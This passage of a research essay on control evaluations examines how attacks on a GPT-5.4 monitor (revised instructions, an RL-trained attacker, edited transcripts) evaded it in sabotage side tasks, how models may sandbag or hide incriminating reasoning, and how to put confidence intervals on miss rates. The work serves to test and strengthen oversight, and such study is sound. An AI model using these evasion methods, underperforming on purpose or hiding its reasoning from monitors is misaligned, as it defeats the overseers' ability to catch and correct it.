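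The team improved the attacks using only feedback from proxy monitors, which are models standing in for GPT-5.4, and never used GPT-5.4's own verdicts. The main proxy was Qwen 3.8 27B, the same model as the agent, but the team also used GPT-5.6 Luna for much of the training. The miss rates below therefore show how well attacks developed against other monitors work against GPT-5.4. They cover only attacks that completed the side task.

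| Method | Effort | Missed, cloud tasks | Missed, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older instructions | None new | 0.2% and 0.5% | 0.0% and 0.0% |
| Revised instructions | Round 1 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| | Round 2 | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| Trained attacker | 5,500 training attempts | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| | 10,900 | 11.6% | 0.7% |
| | 16,400 | 20.4% | 0.4% |
| | 21,800 | 20.8% | 0.2% |
| Edited transcripts | No edits | 0.3% | 0.0% |
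| | 50 proposed edits each | 18.7% | 8.8% |
| | 100 | 23.0% | 14.8% |
| | 150 | 22.7% | 16.2% |

A developer who ran only the older instructions would have measured a catch rate of at least 99.5% on the cloud tasks. The same monitor, at the same threshold, caught 77% of the edited transcripts. The intervals for training and editing overlap widely, so the experiment doesn't settle which lowers the catch rate more, but both are well separated from the result for the older instructions. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, so the absolute catch rates are hard to judge, but the attacks can still be compared because the monitor and its threshold stayed the same.

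The table makes the rise look smoother than it was. The team had limited success for several weeks. Its first training runs either failed to improve the attacker or made it worse, and the figures for the trained attacker come from the first run that made any progress. If the team had stopped a few weeks earlier, it could have reported in good faith that a determined effort had failed to get past the monitor.

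Miss rates also vary widely around the average from one side task to another, and the pattern depends on the method. On the side task about hardware keys, the monitor caught every successful attack by the trained model but missed 74% of the edited transcripts. On another, which loosened a company's restrictions on internet access, it missed a third of the trained model's attacks and none of the edited transcripts. If a red team could use the best method for each side task, the average miss rate over the five side tasks with enough successes to measure would be about 42%. That figure is inflated because it uses the largest of several noisy estimates for each task. But the 23% average is for the best single method, and an adversary could use more than one.

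### A second environment

The low miss rates in LinuxArena, the set of software jobs, are less reassuring than they look, because the team had developed the revised instructions and the trained attacker only on the cloud tasks, and neither transferred well. The miss rate fell from 6.4% on the cloud tasks to 0.2% in LinuxArena for the revised instructions, and from 20.8% to at most 0.7% for the trained attacker.

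But the edited transcripts reached 16.2% on LinuxArena, and the team had developed those edits on LinuxArena's own transcripts. The monitor may therefore seem strong there partly because nobody had tailored the other two methods to that setting. The comparison can't confirm this, because editing differs from the other methods in other ways too. The team never trained an attacker directly on LinuxArena, which would be the obvious next experiment.

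With Qwen as the monitor, the pattern reversed. Qwen missed 11.1% of the attacks from the round-two instructions on the cloud tasks and 36.8% in LinuxArena. Part of that gap already existed with the older instructions, whose attacks Qwen missed 8.3% and 12.3% of the time in LinuxArena, against 0.0% and 2.5% on the cloud tasks. So a proxy monitor can be useful for developing attacks and still poorly predict how the real monitor will do elsewhere. The two monitors missed almost the same share of the most heavily trained attacker's work on the cloud tasks (20.4% and 20.8%) but very different shares in LinuxArena (30.3% and 0.2%).

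### Access, feedback and stopping

An evaluator running such a test must first decide what the red team may know. Griffin and colleagues had the monitor's prompt and used it when writing new instructions. Depending on the deployment, this may be more than a real agent would know. An internal agent working on the company's own code might come across the prompt, while an agent that a customer runs on their own machines probably would not. The evaluator should give the red team the same access the real agent would have, or deliberately give it more and report doing so.

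Evaluators must also choose whether to use feedback from the real monitor when developing attacks. Leaving it out guards against attacks that only exploit a quirk of one model, but it also rules out the most direct way to search for strong attacks. Griffin and colleagues say that optimising against the real monitor could produce stronger attacks and reveal further weaknesses. A deployed agent would usually get little feedback, because being flagged may end its deployment. But it may have had plenty during training if the developer trained it against a similar monitor.

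A plateau in the miss rate may be a poor signal to stop adding effort. On the cloud tasks, both of the strongest methods leveled off against GPT-5.4 but were still improving against the Qwen monitor. Between the last two measurements, the trained attacker's miss rate against Qwen rose from 13.8% to 20.4%, and the edited transcripts' rose from 14.3% to 16.0%. One explanation is that the later effort went into beating the proxies and had stopped carrying over to GPT-5.4. In that case the plateau reflects the limits of the feedback, and better feedback might raise the miss rate further. Stopping at a plateau would also have ended the work too early, during the first weeks when nothing worked.

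Setting the red team's budget in advance is safer because it stops a developer from ending the search while the monitor still looks good, though it doesn't guarantee that the red team finds the monitor's weaknesses. The developer can then publish the miss rate at each level of effort instead of a single figure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does something similar for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it has been trained to refuse. It reports how often the model resists jailbreaks at different attacker budgets, and with a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it resists all *n*.

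The effort put into attacks on monitors is hard to measure. Griffin and colleagues report it in rounds of revision, training attempts and proposed edits, which can't be converted into one another. Hours of skilled work and the cost of computing would be closer to a common scale. A report should also state what the red team could see, how often it got feedback, and which approaches it abandoned. Readers cannot infer the effort from the finished attack. The effort went into finding the round-two instructions, and when a model condensed them to several shorter lengths, the miss rate stayed between 4.5% and 7.0%, even for a version less than a fifth as long.

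### How much a failed red team proves

If a red team uses its full budget and the monitor catches every attack, how reassuring that result is depends on how likely the team was to find a weakness if one existed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this point about tests for harmful behaviour in models, and it also applies to monitors.

Let *q*₁ be the chance that the red team reports a serious weakness when the monitor has one, and *q*₀ the chance when it has none. By Bayes' rule, if the red team reports no serious weakness, the odds that the monitor has one are multiplied by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). Suppose the odds start even and the red team never raises a false alarm. If it finds real weaknesses 95% of the time, finding none lowers the probability of a weakness from 50% to about 5%. If it finds them 30% of the time, the probability falls only to 41%.

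Estimating *q*₁ requires a positive control, a case where the evaluator already knows the right answer. When testing models, this is a reference model known to have the capability in question. Almost no evaluations report how often their procedure succeeds on such a model, and according to the paper, a null result cannot be interpreted without that figure. For monitors, the control would be one with a known weakness. The GPT-5.4 monitor can now serve as one, because it misses a fifth or more of some attacks on the cloud tasks. Testing with the older instructions revealed almost none of this weakness, so a developer who tests a new monitor with those instructions alone and finds nothing has learned very little. A proper control would use several monitors with different weaknesses.

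### When weak attacks look like a strong monitor

The simplest way to get a high catch rate from a poor monitor is to test it against an unskilled red team. Poor elicitation has the same effect when the attacker is an AI model that refuses the task or holds back.

Counting refusals as failed attacks makes a monitor look better, as AISI's sandbox figures showed. Excluding refusals corrects this, but leaves only the tasks the model was willing to attempt. A model may well refuse the most harmful side tasks and attempt the mild ones, so the resulting catch rate would describe the monitor's performance on the least serious harms.

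Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot, because the transcript shows an attacker that tried and did badly. This is a particular worry when the agent's own model plays the attacker, as is common in control evaluations. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitors, could underperform in evaluations without being detected. If a model can do that when asked, a tester cannot conclude that the attacker did its best just because a monitor flagged nothing. Training the attacker on the outcome, as Griffin and colleagues did, makes holding back more difficult because the training rewards whatever succeeds. But in their early runs the attacker failed to learn, presumably for ordinary technical reasons, and a model resisting the training would look much the same from outside.

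On OpenAI's own biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi thinks the best explanation is that the model sensed it was being tested in some cases and was less inclined to do well. Differences between the tests could also explain the gap, and nothing published so far rules out either explanation.

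Knowing it is being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. An attacker that thinks the test is only an exercise might likewise hide less carefully, which would make the monitor look better than it is.

Some side tasks produce no miss rate because the attacker can't complete them. In LinuxArena, one side task was to steal a model's weights, and more than 200 attempts all failed, including those with the old and revised instructions and those by the trained attacker. On the cloud tasks, the attacker managed to create a hidden administrator account once in 105 attempts. Griffin and colleagues rightly give no miss rate where there were fewer than five successes. If a tester counted failed attempts as catches,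 the monitor would get a near-perfect record on weight theft, one of the gravest things an agent could do, even though there were no completed thefts to test it on.

### The case for unrealistic advantages

Evaluators usually make the estimate conservative by giving the red team advantages that the agent would not have, such as more knowledge, attempts and feedback. They then treat the resulting miss rate as an upper limit on how often the agent could evade the monitor.

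A monitor's miss rate in use depends on which strategies the agent would choose, and nobody knows that. Conservative testing is attractive because it doesn't require a forecast of those choices. The tester uses a red team's choices instead, which should lean further towards strategies that the monitor tends to miss. If the monitor misses only 1% of the red team's attacks, it should miss at most 1% of the agent's, whichever strategies the agent prefers.

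Developers plan for security in a similar way. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), Google DeepMind assumes in its AI Control Roadmap, for planning purposes, that a powerful agent could be misaligned and actively try to evade oversight. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests the isolated environments in which it trains its models by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Underestimating the miss rate is also worse than overestimating it, because a developer who underestimates it may lose control of a model, while overestimating it leads only to extra review or a later release. A strong red team failing despite every advantage is about the best result a control evaluation can produce.

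Griffin and colleagues object that giving the red team more advantages makes a high miss rate easier to dismiss as unrealistic, and their own experiment is open to this criticism. A developer could point out that no deployed agent gets a hundred rounds of edits to the record of its own actions, and that nobody ran the edited tool calls. Both points are fair, but the trained attacker did act in the environment, and the monitor missed 20.8% of its successful attacks even though it had no feedback from that monitor and started from a less capable model. To conclude that the true rate is nearer 0.5% than 23%, the developer would have to argue that attacks produced with the old instructions resemble real misconduct more closely than the later attacks do, and nobody has evidence that they do.

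There is still a statistical reason to take the dismissal seriously. A red team with enough advantages would beat any monitor, so *q*₀ would be as high as *q*₁ and the red team's success would not distinguish a good monitor from a bad one. A developer can limit the problem by setting the red team's advantages, and the miss rate that would delay a release, before the test. People would then find it much harder to call the assumptions absurd after seeing the result.

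The other objection is that without very generous advantages, it is difficult to show that a test is conservative. Suppose the red team's advantages triple the miss rate, but wording that the attacker picked up from its instructions gives most attacks away and cuts the rate to a fifth. Together these multiply the true rate by 0.6, so a monitor that would miss 10% of real attempts misses 6% in the test. The evaluator knows about the advantages, which were deliberate, but may never notice the wording. Some sources of error are discovered only afterwards, as the Mythos 5 incident showed. This is the more serious of the two objections, because setting the rules in advance does nothing about an error that nobody has thought of.

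### Legitimacy arguments and judgment calls

Griffin and colleagues ask developers to supply a legitimacy argument, an explicit explanation of why results on these particular simulated attacks support a particular conclusion about the monitor in use. Conservativeness is a common form of this argument, but it usually goes unstated. Griffin and colleagues don't conclude that developers should abandon simulated attacks.

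For Griffin and colleagues' experiment, a legitimacy argument would have to connect staged attacks in a simulated company with what the ordinary agent would do in a real one. The developer would need this argument even if the range of results were narrow. With the two older sets of instructions alone, the range would have been 0.2% to 0.5%, and the developer would still have needed a reason to think a stronger attack could not have widened it. Griffin and colleagues call strong legitimacy arguments an open problem. One approach they did not explore is to restrict the search to attacks that keep features likely to matter in deployment, which might answer the objection that the strongest attacks are unrealistic.

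A researcher at Redwood Research reached a related view by trying to write a full safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, the researcher once thought that control evaluations could turn a red team and some computing power into a reliable bound on risk. The researcher no longer believes this, because every step rests on assumptions, such as those behind the testers' choice of tasks. The tasks might be useless if real agents pursue plans over periods too long to simulate. Testing a threat that involves a particular kind of file requires tasks that contain such files, so even the choice of environment depends on a guess about the danger. The researcher doubts that experiments can settle all of these questions and expects safety cases to involve a fair amount of judgment.

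The two positions are more compatible than they may seem. A developer would write down its judgment calls in a legitimacy argument, so that outsiders can dispute them. Redwood Research adds that a mistaken judgment about the test may not matter while agents are far too weak to beat their safeguards. As agents get closer to beating them, the same mistake can reverse the conclusion, and the author thinks control evaluations may then no longer justify high confidence. Griffin and colleagues found their spread of results even though their agent was less capable than its monitor, which might have suggested a comfortable margin.

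### What the system cards disclose

According to Griffin and colleagues, all three leading American developers reported control evaluations of their monitors in the autumn of 2026: Anthropic in its card for Claude Opus 5.5, Google DeepMind in its safety report for Gemini 4, and OpenAI in its card for GPT-6.2 Astra. The methods vary. Griffin and colleagues cite the Opus 5.5 card as earlier work that used reinforcement learning to test monitors, and the card for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, as an example of attacks made by instruction. In their own experiment, the best result was 20.8% with reinforcement learning and 6.4% with instruction. Two companies with equally good monitors could therefore publish quite different miss rates, and the company that put more effort into its attacks would appear to have the worse monitor.

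The companies state their headline conclusions mostly in words. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks, but gives no miss rate, false-alarm rate or measure of red-team effort for that claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), in a passage that thezvi quotes, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. Thezvi takes this to mean that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, for now. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. That may be right, but a reader can't derive a catch rate from an overall judgment of risk.

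System cards also report the share of all activity in which a monitor found misconduct, which is easy to mistake for a catch rate. For the earlier Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that monitoring caught attempts to get round restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A figure of exactly 0.01% would mean that misconduct occurred in 0.0125% of completions if the monitor caught 80% of it, and in 0.125% if it caught 8%.

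The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour roughly half as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI counts as a sign of better alignment. But OpenAI also reports in the same card that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the monitor's catch rate had fallen from 80% to 40% between the two models, the number of flags would have halved with no change in behaviour.

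## Turning counts of misses into an interval

A red team counts how many attacks succeeded and how many of those the monitor missed. Dividing the second count by the first estimates the miss rate, but another batch of attacks from the same attack policy would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of estimates that accounts for this variation. If someone repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

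AI researchers were late to adopt such intervals. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, noted that they tended to bold the highest score without checking whether its lead was more than noise, and urged them to report a standard error with every score. Miller's formulas suit benchmarks with thousands of questions. A monitor test often has at most a few hundred attacks and a miss rate near zero, so it needs other methods.

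### Error in the threshold

The calculation starts with the harmless transcripts, because the tester uses them to set the threshold that the miss rate depends on. Suppose a tester has 60 of them and wants a 5% false-alarm rate. The tester ranks them by the monitor's score and puts the threshold just below the third-highest score, so that the monitor flags three. A different 60 transcripts would have given a different threshold. The exact interval for three flags out of 60 runs from about 1% to 14%, so the monitor's true false-alarm rate might be well below or well above the nominal 5%.

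The catch rate changes with the true false-alarm rate. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless transcripts follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.9. The monitor then catches 57% of attacks if its true false-alarm rate is 5%, about 30% if it is 1%, and 77% if it is 14%. An interval around the miss rate does not include this variation unless the tester also varies the threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) does this by re-splitting the harmless data 500 times, each time setting the threshold on one part and measuring on the rest.

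Adding harmless transcripts narrows the range, but slowly at strict thresholds. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), which covers a related family of methods, suggests that about 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes. With 1,000 harmless transcripts, the exact interval is 3.7% to 6.5% for a 5% target. For a 1% target it is 0.5% to 1.8%, which is wider relative to the target because only ten transcripts lie above the threshold. *FARE* (2026), a study of image forensics, gives a range of 0.05% to 0.17% for a 0.1% target with 10,000 examples.

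A developer may want 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that this takes at least 59 independent harmless transcripts. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of no flags among 59 would be 0.95 to the power 59, which is just under 5%. With only 59 or 60 transcripts, the threshold has to be at the highest harmless score so that the monitor flags none of them, and the monitor catches fewer attacks as a result. For a 1% limit, the minimum is 299 transcripts, according to *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026). One of Gao's test sets had only 23 independent harmless examples, too few even for a 10% limit. Gao reported no usable threshold for that set, although the monitor had raised no false alarms.

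The harmless transcripts must be independent, and ten runs of one task are not. If reviewers deal with whole tasks, false alarms also add up within each task. At 5% per run, a task with ten independent runs has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The harmless transcripts must also resemble those the monitor will later be used on. In another of Gao's tests, on agents that had read planted instructions, two monitors with thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases.

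A tester should not measure the reported false-alarm rate on the same transcripts used to set the threshold. Trying several thresholds on the evaluation data and keeping the best will make the monitor look better than it is. The same problem arises with antibody tests. *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* notes that exact intervals are accurate only if the threshold came from a separate data set. That study used one data set for both the threshold and the intervals, so it considered only a restricted class of thresholds and described its intervals as approximate.

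### No misses in *n* attacks

With the threshold fixed, the tester can put a limit on the miss rate. The simplest case is also the one developers hope for, in which the monitor catches everything. Let *p* be the true miss rate. If the attacks are independent, the chance that the monitor misses none of *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

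For 180 attacks and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1.7%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty tests of 180 attacks would end without a miss.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this approximation, called the rule of three, to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, and advises using it for *n* above 30. For smaller *n* it is a little too high. For 20 trials it gives 15%, but the exact limit is 13.9%, as *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports for a test of an AI evaluation system. To claim a miss rate below 1%, a tester needs 299 independent attacks without a miss, and to claim one below 0.1%, about 3,000.

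When a monitor misses no attacks, the upper limit on its miss rate depends only on the size of the test. Catching 20 attacks out of 20 gives a limit eight times as high as catching 180 out of 180. Regulators of medicines use the rule of three for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can overstate how common such effects are. A high limit from a small test is a reason to test more, but it is little evidence that the monitor is bad.

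The upper limit depends on the confidence level and on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided, so a report should state both. Statistical software usually prints a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end and gives an upper limit of 2.0% for 180 attacks. A developer who wants 99% confidence on one side replaces 0.05 with 0.01 and gets an upper limit of 2.5%.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution for the miss rate before the test, and updates it with the counts. With a uniform prior, which treats every miss rate as equally likely, the 95% upper limit after 180 catches and no misses is 1.6%, almost the same as the exact limit. The best single estimate depends more on the prior. It is 0.55% with the uniform prior and 0.28% with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice meant to be neutral. Because neutral priors can disagree in this way, Winkler, Smith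 and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should use a prior that reflects what they already know. They also warn against using a cautious upper limit in later calculations as if it were the estimate. If a developer multiplies the upper limits for the miss rate, the number of attempts and the damage, the result can be far higher than the damage anyone expects.

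### When the monitor misses a few

When a monitor has missed some attacks, the exact 95% interval, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives both a lower and an upper limit on its miss rate. The upper limit is the miss rate at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing that few misses or fewer, and the lower limit is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or more. For 40 misses in 200 attacks, the interval runs from about 15% to 26%.

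Miller's method relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages of large samples follow a bell curve. The standard error of a miss rate *r* is the square root of *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For 40 misses in 200, this gives 14% to 26%, close to the exact result. For one miss in 180, it gives −0.5% to 1.6%, whereas the exact interval is 0.01% to 3.1%. For no misses, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width.

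Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often intervals based on the central limit theorem contain the true score by simulating evaluations of 3 to 100 questions where that score was known. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. They recommend either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, an approximation that stays accurate near 0 and 1. They consider the exact interval too wide, but for a claim that a monitor rarely misses, an interval that is somewhat too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

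Having enough attacks matters more than choosing among the better formulas. McGrath and Burke (2021) argue in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* that the margin of error should be judged relative to the rate. A margin of two percentage points is good for a miss rate of 20% but useless for one of 1%. Measuring a 1% miss rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 independent attacks, more than Griffin and colleagues' experiment had for any attack policy.

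### Several transcripts from one task

Those calculations assume that the attacks are independent, which is rarely true of test attacks. Suppose the 180 transcripts come from 30 tasks, six from each, as Griffin and colleagues did for several of their attack policies. If the monitor catches one attempt to loosen a particular firewall, it will probably catch the next one, so the second catch adds less information than the first.

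Survey statisticians measure this with the within-task correlation ρ, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. With *m* transcripts per task, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With six transcripts per task and a correlation of 0.5 between transcripts from the same task, the design effect is 3.5. The 180 transcripts then count as about 51 independent trials (180 / 3.5). With no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 1.7% to about 5.7%, and a different correlation would give a different limit.

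| Within-task correlation | Effective trials | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 1.7% |
| 0.04 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 51 | 5.7% |
| 0.74 | 38 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Using an effective number of trials in the exact formula is an approximation that tends to be conservative. In a common model that draws each task's miss rate from a beta distribution, a correlation of 0.5 gives a limit of about 4.0%.

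The correlations come from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), which studied two benchmarks of AI ability. The correlation was 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository and 0.74 for school maths questions that differ only in names and numbers. A score on 100 maths questions had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points if the questions came from 100 templates and 9.2 if they came from ten. Miller had found a similar effect in a reading test with many questions about each passage, where allowing for the grouping made the standard error three times as large.

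Adding tasks therefore lowers the limit much more than adding transcripts per task. With 30 tasks, six transcripts per task and a correlation of 0.5, doubling the transcripts per task lowers the limit from 5.7% to 5.3%. Doubling the number of tasks instead takes the same number of new transcripts and lowers the limit to 2.9%.

A tester can't estimate the correlation from a test without misses, because all the outcomes are the same. Qiu advises taking the value from outside the test, such as from earlier results on the same benchmark. For the programming tasks, results from three earlier systems were enough to predict the spread for a typical new one, but the correlation varied from system to system. A tester could estimate the correlation from weaker monitors, or from attack policies that got past the monitor being tested more often, and should then show the limit for a range of correlations.

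The tester also has to decide what counts as a task. Griffin and colleagues' 30 cloud tasks pair various main tasks with only six side tasks, and the miss rate differs greatly between side tasks. Suppose the monitor always missed some kinds of side task and always caught the rest. If the tester then saw no misses on the six side tasks, the upper limit on the share of kinds it misses would be 39%, however many transcripts the tester collected for each. That limit applies only if the claim extends beyond these six kinds of harm to others like them.

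### The bootstrap, and why it fails at zero

Griffin and colleagues computed their intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates the spread by resampling the data at several levels. They drew 30 tasks at random from the original 30, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. They then resampled the transcripts within each chosen task, and the monitor's verdicts on each chosen transcript, in the same way. They calculated the miss rate of the resampled data and repeated the procedure 2,000 times. The middle 95% of these miss rates form the interval.

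The method doesn't require an estimate of the within-task correlation, because it resamples whole tasks, including or leaving out all of a task's transcripts together. For 100 edited transcripts on the cloud tasks, with a miss rate of 23.0%, it gave an interval of 10.8% to 36.8%, about 1.6 times as wide as the interval for 100 independent attacks. If the transcripts came evenly from 25 tasks, a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5 would explain the difference, depending on how much width the repeated resampling itself adds. For the fully trained attacker, whose interval was 12.5% to 29.6%, the same reasoning gives a correlation of at most about 0.15. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore a cautious but not extreme choice for such tests.

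The bootstrap breaks down at zero misses. If every verdict in the data is a catch, so is every verdict in every resample, and all 2,000 miss rates are zero. This happened in Griffin and colleagues' published results. With one of the older sets of instructions in LinuxArena, about 125 of 198 attempts (63%) succeeded, and the monitor missed none of them. The printed interval runs from 0.0% to 0.0%, but the exact one-sided upper limit is about 2.4%, and clustering would raise it. On a single side task, the monitor caught all 30 of the trained attacker's successes against the hardware-key rule. The printed interval is again 0.0% to 0.0%, but the exact limit is 9.5% even if the 30 were independent.

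Miss rates just above zero have the same problem in a milder form. Another row, for the cloud tasks, has a miss rate of 0.2% and an interval of 0.0% to 1.2%, from about 142 successful attacks. If the monitor had missed none of them, the exact upper limit would have been 2.1%, which is above the printed interval.

Resampling gives unreliable intervals when there are few tasks, even if there are plenty of misses, because it can only reuse the variety already in the data. When Qiu resampled whole templates in the maths benchmark, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. For programming tasks, they contained it 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, intervals from standard errors adjusted for the grouping also contained the true value too rarely on small samples. Only a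 Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage throughout. A tester with few tasks can use such a model or widen a simple interval using an outside estimate of the correlation. When there are no misses, the exact limit based on the effective number of trials is easier to compute and check.

### The worst of several attack policies

Red teams try several attack policies and tend to report the one the monitor missed most. That policy's measured miss rate is probably too high, because a policy can come top through a lucky draw of transcripts as well as through a higher true miss rate. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse, and Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that it makes ordinary intervals for the winner invalid. If ten policies all have a true miss rate of 10% and a tester measures each on 100 independent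 attacks, the highest of the ten measured rates will be about 15% on average.

To remove the bias, the red team should choose the policy on one set of tasks and test it on new ones. New transcripts from the same tasks would not be enough, since the policy may have done best because it suited those tasks. Griffin and colleagues trained their attacker on five of the six cloud side tasks and then tested it on all six, so the 20.8% figure mostly reflects kinds of attack it had trained on.

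If the tester holds back 15 of the 30 tasks for the final measurement, the upper limit on the miss rate when no misses are observed rises from 5.7% to 11% at a correlation of 0.5. Zrnic and Fithian's correction gives a valid interval for the winner without splitting the data, which may be the better choice when tasks are scarce.

Testing on fresh tasks does not correct a scoring model's errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that splitting the data removes the bias due to noise, but not the bias due to errors in the model that scores the options. The edited transcripts could have this problem, because a judging model decided whether each edited attack would still have worked, and a search over many edits can favour those that the judge wrongly accepts. The same judge would make the same kind of mistake on new tasks. Actually running the edited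 actions would show whether the attacks still work.

The chosen policy may also not be the worst one. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates predicting how the selected option will do from estimating how the truly best option would do. For monitors, a second run on fresh tasks does the first. The policy with the highest true miss rate may have had a poor batch in the first run and not been chosen, so the second run can understate the worst case even among the policies tested. A tester can instead set limits that hold for every policy at once by dividing the 5% by the number of policies. If the monitor missed nothing from ten policies with 180 independent attacks each, the tester uses 0.005 in the formula, which raises each limit from 1.7% to 2.9%. The developer can then be 95% confident that none of the ten policies has a miss rate above 2.9%.

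Selecting among monitors is more dangerous than selecting among attacks. A developer who tries ten versions of the monitor's prompt against one set of attacks and keeps the version with the fewest misses will report a miss rate that is too low. That monitor also needs a second run on fresh tasks.

Averaging over the policies avoids the winner's curse, but it estimates the miss rate for an agent that picks its attack policy at random from the red team's list. On the cloud tasks, the best results were 0.2% and 0.5% for the two older sets of instructions, 6.4% for the revised instructions, 20.8% for the trained attacker and 23.0% for the edited transcripts. These average 10%, but the average rises to 17% without the two older sets, even though the monitor is the same and no attack has become stronger. A developer could make the average as low as it liked by adding weak policies, and pooling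 the transcripts would also narrow the interval. A real agent has no reason to follow the proportions in the red team's list, so the average makes sense only if someone can justify the weights.

### Beyond sampling error

All these intervals describe one source of error, chance variation in the transcripts and tasks the tester drew from a given attack policy. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* accordingly presents its zero count as a limit for cases drawn in the same way, not a guarantee for kinds of case it did not sample.

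The choice of attack policy can affect a monitor's measured miss rate far more than sampling error does. On the cloud tasks, the miss rate for the edited transcripts was 23.0%, about nineteen times the 1.2% upper end of the interval for one set of older instructions. That interval was valid for attacks made with those instructions. A hundred times as many transcripts from the same instructions would have made it about ten times narrower but would not have moved it closer to 23.0%.

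Wrong labels, artifacts of how the test was built and an attacker that holds back can also shift the result up or down by more than the width of the interval. A larger sample does not reduce any of these errors. The error from strategies that no red team has tried is the hardest to reduce, because the counts contain no information about how often the monitor would miss them.

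## Whether a catch rate can be bounded without knowing every strategy

Suppose an agent has 1,000 strategies for doing harm. The monitor always catches 995 of them and never catches the other five. A tester who tries 100 different strategies chosen at random will see no misses about 59% of the time. The formula for zero misses then gives an upper limit of 3.0% on the miss rate. That limit is correct for strategies drawn at random, because the monitor misses only 0.5% of them. But if the agent finds one of the five and keeps using it, the monitor will never catch the agent.

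Testing more strategies improves the odds only slowly. The tester would have to try about 450 of the 1,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one of the five, and 950 if there were only one. Both figures assume a complete list of strategies, which nobody has for a real agent.

The tester could sort strategies into a few classes and use the catch rate for the worst class instead of the average. In *ConfGuard* (2026), a study of AI agents that plan machine maintenance, a validator checked each plan. With one of the models, Gemma-3-12B, it stepped in on 63% of ordinary queries, but on 82% under an attack that pushed every query into one class. The ordinary average therefore gave no upper limit on the validator's workload under attack, whereas the rate for the worst class did, for all five models. This approach works if the classes cover everything the attacker can do and the rate within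 a class doesn't depend on which strategy the attacker picks from it. Nobody knows how to draw up such classes for a general-purpose agent.

Monitors made of fixed rules have a similar limit. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (2026) proves that if each rule recognises one pattern of tool calls, a monitor with *n* rules catches at most *n*/*m* of attacks spread evenly over *m* patterns. For example, 20 rules catch at most 10% of attacks spread over 200 patterns. The limit doesn't apply to a rule that checks an outcome, such as whether the hardware-key requirement is still in the configuration, because it covers every pattern that leads to that outcome.

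### Estimating what a test has not yet found

A tester can at least estimate how much of the attack policy's range the test has covered. The method goes back to wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good. The tester sorts *n* random samples into kinds and counts the kinds that appear exactly once, *f*₁. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample will be of a new kind is *f*₁/*n*, because each of the *n* samples was equally likely to come last. The last sample is of a new kind only if no other sample shares its kind, and this is true of *f*₁ of them.

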